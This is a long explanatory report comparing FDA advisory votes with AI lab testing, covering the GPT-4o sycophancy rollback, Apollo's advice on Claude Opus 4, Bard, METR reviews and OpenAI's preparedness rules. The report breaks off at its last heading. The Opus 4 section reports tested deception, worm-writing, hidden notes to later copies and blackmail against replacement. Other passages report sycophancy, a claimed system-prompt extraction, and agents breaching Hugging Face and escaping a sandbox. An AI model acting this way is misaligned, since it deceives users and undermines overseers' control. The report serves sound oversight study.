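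Testers who work for an AI lab have an exclusive tie to the company whose product they judge. If this tie makes them more lenient, as the 2014 study suggests, their approval is worth less than an outsider's. Their objections may be worth more, because they object despite the tie.

### Califf's case against up-or-down votes

Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, argued in 2023 that the agency should put less emphasis on panel votes. He said the purpose of a panel "is not to produce gladiator votes" (Eglovitch, 2023, *Califf*). He thought full-time officials should decide whether to approve a drug, and that the best advice was about other questions. He also complained that meetings were too rushed and might not include the right experts. In 2024 he added, "If we always agreed, we wouldn't need advice" (*Remarks by Dr. Califf and Dr. Bumpus at the FDA Public Meeting*).

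Two of his own senior officials disagreed, as Eglovitch (2024) reported in *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*. Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, said a vote makes members explain why they chose yes or no. Richard Pazdur, the head of the FDA's cancer centre, said drug companies hear "what they want to hear" in meetings with reviewers, whereas a vote makes the panel's view clear. An article in *Worst Pills, Best Pills News* argued that without a vote the FDA itself could more easily "spin" the discussion or disregard the advice.

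Califf is right that a vote count leaves out much of what a panel knows. Newham and Midjord estimate that consumer representatives needed to be about 67% sure before voting yes, compared with 49% for patient representatives. Two such members could agree that a drug had a 60% chance of being good and still vote opposite ways. This is a reason to record members' reasoning as well as their votes. Voting is still useful because, without a count, people can mistake one forceful objector for a majority or a quiet majority for a few isolated doubters.

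### What separate written verdicts would add

We could more easily judge how strong a warning OpenAI's testers gave about the GPT-4o update if we knew how many people had tried the model and whether they had discussed it with each other before giving their views.

A lab could easily have each tester write down a verdict before talking to the others. Testers would record whether they would release the model, how confident they are, what they noticed, and which conversations showed it. The lab would then know how many testers had no complaint and whether the objectors had found the same fault. If three testers separately write that the model agreed with everything they said, they have probably found a real fault. If one finds it too wordy, another too cold and the third too agreeable, their objections may reflect differences in taste.

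Asking testers for reasons may discourage them from reporting a concern they can't explain. The FDA reduces this problem by having advisory committee members vote before they justify their votes. A lab's form could do the same by asking for the verdict first and accepting "I can't say why" as a reason.

Panel members learn what their colleagues know through discussion, so written verdicts shouldn't replace it. A lab could preserve independent first impressions by collecting verdicts before the testers discuss them, then ask for a second round afterward. It should keep both sets, because a tester who drops an objection may have heard a good answer or may just have given in to the group. The FDA studies don't test this two-stage method.

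The FDA's practice of publishing each panel member's vote by name may not suit a lab's own staff. Panel members are outsiders whose jobs don't depend on the agency, while a lab's testers may have to object to a launch that their managers want. The Management Science researchers suggest that disagreeing may be riskier inside an organisation. A lab could have someone outside the product team collect the verdicts and remove the names before passing them on, as long as it keeps a private record of who gave each verdict to check later whose warnings came true.

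With enough of these records, a lab could also measure how far its testers agree. The raw percentage is misleading when objections are rare. Suppose two testers each object to 10% of the model versions they try. Even if their objections were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of versions (0.9² + 0.1²), usually because neither had a complaint. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

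*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two testers actually agree on 90% of versions, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. A low kappa could mean that the testers' judgements are mostly noise. It could also mean that one of them knows about mental health and the other about software, so they notice different faults. The lab would need their written reasons to tell which.

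## What did GPT-4o's testers notice, and why did the metrics win?

Most of what the public knows about the GPT-4o testers comes from two accounts. OpenAI published one on 2 May 2025, a week after the release. The other, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts largely agree about the training, the user trial and the reason for launching, but differ on whether anyone had identified the fault before the release.

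### A new reward for pleasing users

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

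A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

*R* = (1 − *w*)*P* + *wU*,

where *P* is its score on the primary signal, *U* is its score for user approval, and *w* is the weight on approval. Someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on *P* and 0.5 on *U*, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With *w* at 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With *w* at 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The switch comes when *w* passes one third.

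The numbers are invented, but they also show why testing each change separately can mislead. OpenAI often tests small training changes one at a time and then combines them. If two changes each moved 0.2 of the weight towards approval, each would look harmless alone, but together they would make the model flatter users. OpenAI says its changes, which also involved memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial on their own. It found that memory made flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

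Training may not have been the only cause. ChatGPT also receives a system prompt, hidden instructions that precede each conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the one used with the update, which included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote at the time that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. In its 2 May account, OpenAI mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy and doesn't say whether the testers had tried the model with the same instructions that users later got. If they hadn't, they may have seen a milder version of the fault.

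### What each check found

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec already had a rule against it. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

Anthropic, a rival lab, had developed such a test in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public collections of test questions. These might not have caught this fault, though, because a model that refuses to change a factual answer to suit the user can still flatter the user.

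The user trial favoured the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, picked the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. A version that staff called HH stood out because, according to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The hands-on testers were less happy, but the two accounts describe their complaint differently.

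| Question | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had doubts? | Some expert testers | The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, according to one member |
| What had they noticed? | The model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style | It was too eager to keep talking, and it validated users in over-the-top language |
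| Had anyone named sycophancy? | Staff had discussed the risk for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing | Yes; the team created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss it, according to three employees |

### The decision and the rollback

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the other evidence was positive. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and has since called this "the wrong call".

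That framing leaves out the option of a short delay for extra testing. OpenAI could have collected the conversations that bothered the testers, run the same prompts on the previous version, and compared the answers. It may have seen little need for this because it expected the update to be fairly subtle.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

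Georgetown Law's brief, published that July, still listed basic questions about the decision as open, including who authorised the release, how the update scored on OpenAI's safety metrics, and what score it needed.

### Why the trial couldn't catch the fault

The training had rewarded the model for answers that users liked, and the trial then measured whether users liked its answers. Both a more helpful model and a more flattering one would have done well on that test. The testers' doubts had made it important to know which one OpenAI had built, but the good result was almost no evidence either way.

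The trial may have made the problem worse, because OpenAI was using it to choose among several versions as well as to check the final one. If those versions were about equally capable but differed in how much they flattered people, choosing the one users liked best would tend to select the most flattering. User approval would then have pushed the model towards sycophancy in both training and selection.

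OpenAI could have known about this weakness beforehand. Preference models learn to predict which answers people will like, and a 2023 Anthropic study described by Georgetown Law found that they sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

Counting how many people return each day doesn't solve the problem on its own, because a rise could mean either that a model is more helpful or that vulnerable people are becoming dependent on it. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often.

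OpenAI also said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment that is pleasant once may grate by the tenth time. For someone with a delusion, the danger may come from weeks of agreement, which a rating of a single answer would miss.

A larger trial could have detected serious harm to a small group, but only if OpenAI had looked for it. The company later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial that gave HH to 5,000 people would have included three or four such users. OpenAI would have needed about 34,000 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a small fraction of its 500 million weekly users. But in early 2025 it wasn't yet searching conversations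 for signs of psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The public complaints after the launch don't necessarily mean that the trial misjudged what most users wanted. They came from the most vocal users, and the average user may have kept enjoying the flattery. OpenAI could have measured average approval correctly and still been wrong to treat it as a reason to launch.

### How much was warning and how much was hindsight?

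If OpenAI's account is right, the testers gave only a weak warning. Flattery is partly a matter of tone, so those who disliked the new tone had noticed part of the problem. But nothing in the account suggests that they expected the model to endorse someone's delusions.

The newspaper's version makes the warning much stronger, because excessive validation is what users complained about a few days later. If the team responsible for the model's tone shared the objection, OpenAI came closer to overruling its own reviewers than to setting aside a few outvoted testers. However, the evidence for the team's view is one member's recollection.

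OpenAI wrote its account within days, when memories were fresh, but the company looks better if nobody had named the fault. The employees spoke to reporters months later, when everyone knew what had gone wrong, and people tend to remember their doubts as clearer than they were. Both accounts could still be true, because staff may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without anyone recording it as a finding of the hands-on tests. The article places the Slack channel before the launch but gives no date.

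Even the weak warning should have led OpenAI to test for flattery. The company knew it had just started rewarding the model for users' approval, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. In March its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had received a series of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to look into it. Even without hindsight, anyone who asked why the new model felt off could have ranked flattery among the most likely explanations. The update had changed other things too, but flattery would have been easy to check.

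We can't tell from this how reliable the testers usually are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the testers had found most of them slightly off, the same remark in April would have meant little. They may also have missed the same fault in the late March version. Altman wrote after the April release that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which would include the March one, and neither account mentions any objection to it.

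### What harm did the update do?

In the days after the release, users posted alarming replies from ChatGPT. Georgetown Law collected several, including one to a person who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. In other replies, it praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" and allegedly supported plans for terrorism. Some of these users were probably joking or trying to provoke the model, so their posts are poor evidence that anyone was hurt, though they are good evidence of how the model behaved.

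The most serious reports cover a much longer period than the roughly four days when HH was the default model, so HH can't account for most of what happened that spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself that April, had started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH came out.

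After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to the late-March version, which staff called GG. OpenAI publicly described GG as having "more balanced behavior", but it was one of the updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. According to the newspaper, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI had therefore put measured performance ahead of a known problem with the model's manner for a second time, though this decision attracted far less attention.

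If OpenAI had only withheld HH, users would have avoided four days of extreme flattery but kept talking to GG, the model already in use. The nearly 50 crises therefore don't measure the harm caused by setting the testers' objection aside. Listening to the testers might have prevented more harm if it had led OpenAI to build a test for sycophancy and run it on GG.

### The lawsuits

The court cases raise the same difficulty, because they mostly concern GPT-4o in general. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate the 12 lawsuits listed in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The first plaintiffs' lawyers had requested this, alleging that ChatGPT was defective by design and that features including "heightened sycophancy" made users dependent on it. In August another judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves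 leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December.

A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case or pause it while the state cases continue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

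State governments have sued too, Florida in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but also cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it was manipulating users to keep them engaged.

These are allegations, and a judge who lets a case proceed hasn't decided that ChatGPT caused a death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that at the start of December 2026 it was still unsettled whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Causation will be hard to prove, since many of the people involved may already have been unwell and nobody can observe what they would have done without the chatbot.

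The lawsuits could still help settle what the testers said. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to obtain terabytes of electronic records from the defendants. If those include the Slack channel, its dated messages would show whether anyone had named sycophancy before 24 April, and perhaps who decided to go ahead.

### Later models

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and allow concerns it couldn't measure to block a launch. It had already begun work on the evaluations and decided to speed it up because of the episode. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had described its fixes only in outline and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

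In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more willing to push back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and said it gave more specific advice, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated crises, but still poor at handling users' feelings of addiction to chatbots. Both results concern people in distress, and a model could respond well to such people while still overpraising an ordinary user's business plan.

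Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. That October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. His message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. HH had stood out in its trial partly because people came back to it every day.

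## What happened when evaluators objected to other AI releases?

Growth was also part of the context for another dispute between OpenAI and its experts, over a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Enough is public about three other disputes to compare them with this one. The safety group Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. Google employees warned against launching the chatbot Bard. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has criticised the reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low.

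### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of experts on how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their job as advising the company, asking questions and helping to define healthy uses of AI. Hours later Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica. He hadn't told his staff first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

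All eight members of the council opposed OpenAI's plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that they warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way to access the adult mode. One member pointed to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

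The case for the feature was partly commercial, since Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. The best measurement supported the council, because at one point OpenAI's age check was classifying about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so at that rate the check would have let through about 12 million of them. Many wouldn't have looked for erotica, but the figure leaves out any who would have borrowed an adult's account. OpenAI could lower the error rate by asking for stronger proof of age, but it would then turn away more adults.

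The warning about dependence is much harder to check before a launch, because a short user trial could miss dependence, just as GPT-4o's trial missed the harm of flattery.

OpenAI kept working on adult mode but planned to allow only text at first. In early March 2026 it postponed the launch indefinitely, though it said the feature was still coming. The Decoder reports that the company wanted to concentrate on other products, and that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* links the delay to resistance from the advisers. Because several reasons were reported, outsiders can't tell how much the council's view affected the decision.

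This is the AI case most like a negative vote by an FDA advisory committee, because outside experts with no power to bind the company reached a collective view. Eight to nothing would be a very strong result on an FDA panel, but it is somewhat weaker here because OpenAI chose all eight experts for their knowledge of well-being, so they were likely to notice the same dangers.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4

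Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a long account of its safety tests. Fortune (2025) highlighted the company's disclosure that an outside group had advised against deploying an early version of the model.

That group was Apollo. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) says the company hired Apollo to look for blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment. Apollo tested a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. In most of the tests, a system prompt told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and Apollo checked whether the model would deceive people or sabotage their work to achieve it.

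The snapshot deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised against deploying it "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often.

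Anthropic largely agreed. Its own staff had noticed much the same behaviour, and it called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning". It also pointed out that the tests were artificial, with toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co.", and that none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. It thought the main cause, though not the only one, was that the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts too readily. In Anthropic's simulations, early versions given such prompts had placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identity information and had searched for weapons-grade nuclear material.

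While investigating, staff found that they had accidentally trained the model without the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it and changed the training in several other ways. In one comparison, a system prompt told the model to help a medical advice app sell sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

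The usual safety scores would have been a poor way to detect this fault. On simple requests that clearly broke Anthropic's rules, the final model responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time, compared with 98.96% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. A model can refuse nearly all such requests from users and still follow a developer's hidden instructions to cause harm.

Anthropic had no results for the final model on Apollo's tests. It believed the model now behaved roughly like its other released models, based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits. That may well be right, but Anthropic had said that obedience to system prompts didn't fully explain Apollo's results. Rerunning Apollo's tests would have been the most direct way to find out whether the rest of the problem had been fixed too.

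The released version still showed some related behaviour. In one set of scenarios, the model read in emails that engineers were about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails implied that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement, and found no sign of such behaviour in ordinary use. It judged the model's overall tendency to misbehave comparable to that of earlier models, but acknowledged that greater capability could increase risk somewhat.

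Anthropic also released the model under ASL-3 safeguards, which were stricter than those on its earlier models. It adopted them as a precaution against the model helping people with weapons, particularly biological ones, not in response to Apollo.

Anthropic later argued that Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk was low. This doesn't show that Apollo's advice was a false alarm, because Apollo had objected to a different snapshot and had doubted that it could do catastrophic damage.

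Apollo advised against releasing the version it had tested or using it internally. Anthropic didn't release that version, but it didn't address the advice about internal use in its reply to Apollo. It is unclear how much difference the objection made, since Anthropic had already seen the problem and might have fixed it anyway.

### Google's Bard

Google launched Bard in March 2023, in a hurry to compete with ChatGPT. A month later, a Bloomberg investigation made the warnings from Google's staff public, and SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) covered the investigation the same day. Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* says that Google had let employees try the chatbot in February. One called it a "pathological liar", and others said it gave dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving.

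One Google employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." About 7,000 colleagues saw the message and many agreed, though they hadn't necessarily tested Bard themselves. PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot* describes a more formal objection, a risk evaluation in which Google's AI governance team raised concerns about Bard's answers. Jen Gennai, who led the team, reportedly overruled it.

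InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"* reports that some other staff disagreed with the critics and thought that the company's safety checks worked and that Bard was safer than other chatbots. Both groups could have been right, because a chatbot can give a diver fatal advice and still be safer than its rivals.

The Google staff named the fault and had examples of it, so their warning was much clearer than the one OpenAI says its testers gave about GPT-4o. People at Google disagreed about how bad a known fault had to be to justify stopping a launch, and more testing wouldn't have settled that. Gennai's reported decision resembles the Elevidys approval, in which a senior FDA official overruled several teams of reviewers.

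Google kept Bard available and later renamed it Gemini. The dangerous answers Bloomberg described came from employees' tests, so they are good evidence of what Bard could output but don't show that anyone was hurt.

### METR's objections to Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In recent disputes over these reports, METR has agreed with the overall conclusion each time but found serious faults in the argument.

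The clearest example is a review that METR (2026) published in May. In a February report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

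A small survey can leave considerable doubt even when everyone gives the same answer. If, hypothetically, 20 randomly chosen employees all said a model could not do some job, up to about 14% of the whole workforce might still think it could. METR separately objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had used only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of those fields. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. The revision could improve the argument but not the release decision, which Anthropic had made before this evidence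 existed.

In August Anthropic published a second report, *Risk Report* (2026), covering its models as of July 2026. The report's case about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, rests on eight claims. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm.

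In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version.

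METR therefore objected to the reasoning but not to the conclusion. The distinction matters most for the next model. Well-tested safeguards that contain one model may also contain a somewhat more capable successor, but if a model is safe mainly because it isn't yet capable enough to do great damage, each gain in ability weakens the safety argument. Anthropic acknowledged among its report's limitations that relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

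Jurkovic and colleagues based the October review only on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

METR went further in November, after seeing much more of Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. This comes closer to objecting to a conclusion. The overall risk can be low even if a company is wrong about whether it has reached the point at which it planned to become more careful.

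### Which objections become public

The table shows how outsiders learned of each dispute and what they would need to know to judge the objection.

| Objection | How it became public | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Adult mode | The Wall Street Journal reported it | How many adults became dependent and how many minors got in, if OpenAI launched the feature |
| Early Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic published Apollo's advice | How often the snapshot would have deceived people in realistic work |
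| Bard | Current and former employees spoke to Bloomberg, which also obtained internal documents | How many people acted on dangerous answers, and with what result |
| Anthropic's risk reports | METR published its reviews, subject to Anthropic's right to remove material | Stronger tests of the same models, or a serious incident involving one |

None of the four cases is a clear success or a clear false alarm. The FDA's record contains both because its panels vote in public, whether or not anything later goes wrong, so researchers could discover that the cancer warning about dapagliflozin had been mistaken. A false alarm inside an AI lab leaves no public record unless the lab publishes it. When a company releases a model over a tester's objection and nothing goes wrong, neither side has much reason to mention the objection.

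An overruled objection is much more likely to become public after a failure. OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update only after users complained and the company withdrew it. Employees who think their company ignored them also have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who think the checks worked, although Bloomberg's account of Bard included both.

If correct warnings become public more often than mistaken ones, the public record can greatly overstate how often overruled objectors are right. Nobody has the real numbers, but as a hypothetical example, suppose labs overrule 100 objections, of which 20 are right and 80 are mistaken. If 80% of the correct warnings become public but only 2% of the mistaken ones do, outsiders will hear of 16 correct warnings and one or two false alarms. They would conclude that overruled objectors are right about 91% of the time, when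 the true figure is 20%.

Judging evaluators only by the objections that labs overruled can also understate their overall accuracy. If managers give way when the evidence is strong and proceed when it is weak, the overruled objections will be the least convincing ones. Outsiders can rarely check an objection that a lab heeded, but they can partly check one about an early version of Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic documented the fault before correcting it.

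Labs also differ in how much they publish. Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized because safety documents for their latest models were late or missing. A company risks bad press if it reports that an evaluator advised against releasing its model, but if it publishes nothing, it appears to have had no objections. Counting public objections would therefore be a poor way to compare labs' safety.

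Companies also publicise restraint when it reflects well on them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic in October by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Disclosures like this make some delayed releases public, but the company chooses which ones.

Outside evaluators with a right to publish could make the record less selective. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR was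 free to give its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers can't check whether that evidence supports those conclusions.

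## Who can stop an AI release, and do the rules give objections any weight?

METR can publish its view of Anthropic's models but can't stop their release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a written policy for models that might be extremely dangerous, and under all three the company itself decides whether to release. The policies differ in who inside the company has a say and in what happens when someone objects.

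### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 15 April 2025, nine days before the GPT-4o update began to reach users. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks whether its models could cause such harm by helping with biological or chemical weapons, enabling cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research.

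Before OpenAI releases a covered model, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can ask for a "deep dive", which may include red teaming by human experts or outside evaluation. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, staff also report on its safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose changes.

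The group's recommendation goes to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, who can reject it. The company's leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who settles any disagreement among them. Under the framework, only the board of directors can stop a release the chief executive wants, because it can reverse decisions. Testers have no right to appeal to the board.

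OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases, it also publishes its reasons for going ahead. The framework doesn't require anyone to record a dissenting member's view or answer an evaluator's objection. The group doesn't have to ask outside experts for an opinion, but if it does, it must treat that opinion as part of the evidence.

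This procedure would not have covered the testers' misgivings about GPT-4o, however strong they were. OpenAI tracks a risk this way only if it is measurable, and the April 2025 version of the framework dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks. The framework covers small updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

The group also depends on staff for its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

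### Has OpenAI used its promise to block launches?

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI made commitments that cover some of what the framework leaves out. It said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like ...", and to explicitly approving the model's behaviour for each launch.

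Under OpenAI's stated policy, a tester's impression can now stop a release. But OpenAI didn't say who would judge the impression, how many testers would have to share it, or what evidence would clear the model for release. Someone has to judge, because the company would release very little if every misgiving blocked a launch. OpenAI also didn't promise to announce when it had blocked a launch for this reason.

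The delay of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 might look like an example. That summer, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found signs that Astra, a different model, might be the first to reach the framework's highest cybersecurity danger level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

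But Astra's metrics were alarming too, so this was not a case of an impression overriding good metrics. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Experts then watched it escape from a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI attributed the delay to these abilities and the need for stronger safeguards, and did not connect it with the May 2025 promise.

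The same release shows how much the framework leaves to judgement. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no number for "sufficiently". In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other protections in case the model didn't refuse, and judged the full set good enough. An evaluator could have objected that the 8.5% of requests Astra didn't refuse were still too many, but under the framework the chief executive would have made the final decision.

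If OpenAI has acted on the promise, outsiders might not know, because it could drop a version that testers disliked without announcing it. The mixed reasons reported for postponing adult mode don't settle the question. OpenAI could settle it by publishing a short list of the candidates it held back and why.

OpenAI has a much firmer rule for automated alarms. Since the Hugging Face incident, software has monitored the company's most capable models during training and testing. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This leaves the people who want to continue to show that it is safe. A human tester's objection to a release doesn't trigger a comparable pause, although a pause in training is easier to reverse than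 a cancelled launch.

OpenAI said in August that it would extend the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. It still used the framework's danger levels for Astra.

### Anthropic's chief executive, board and trust

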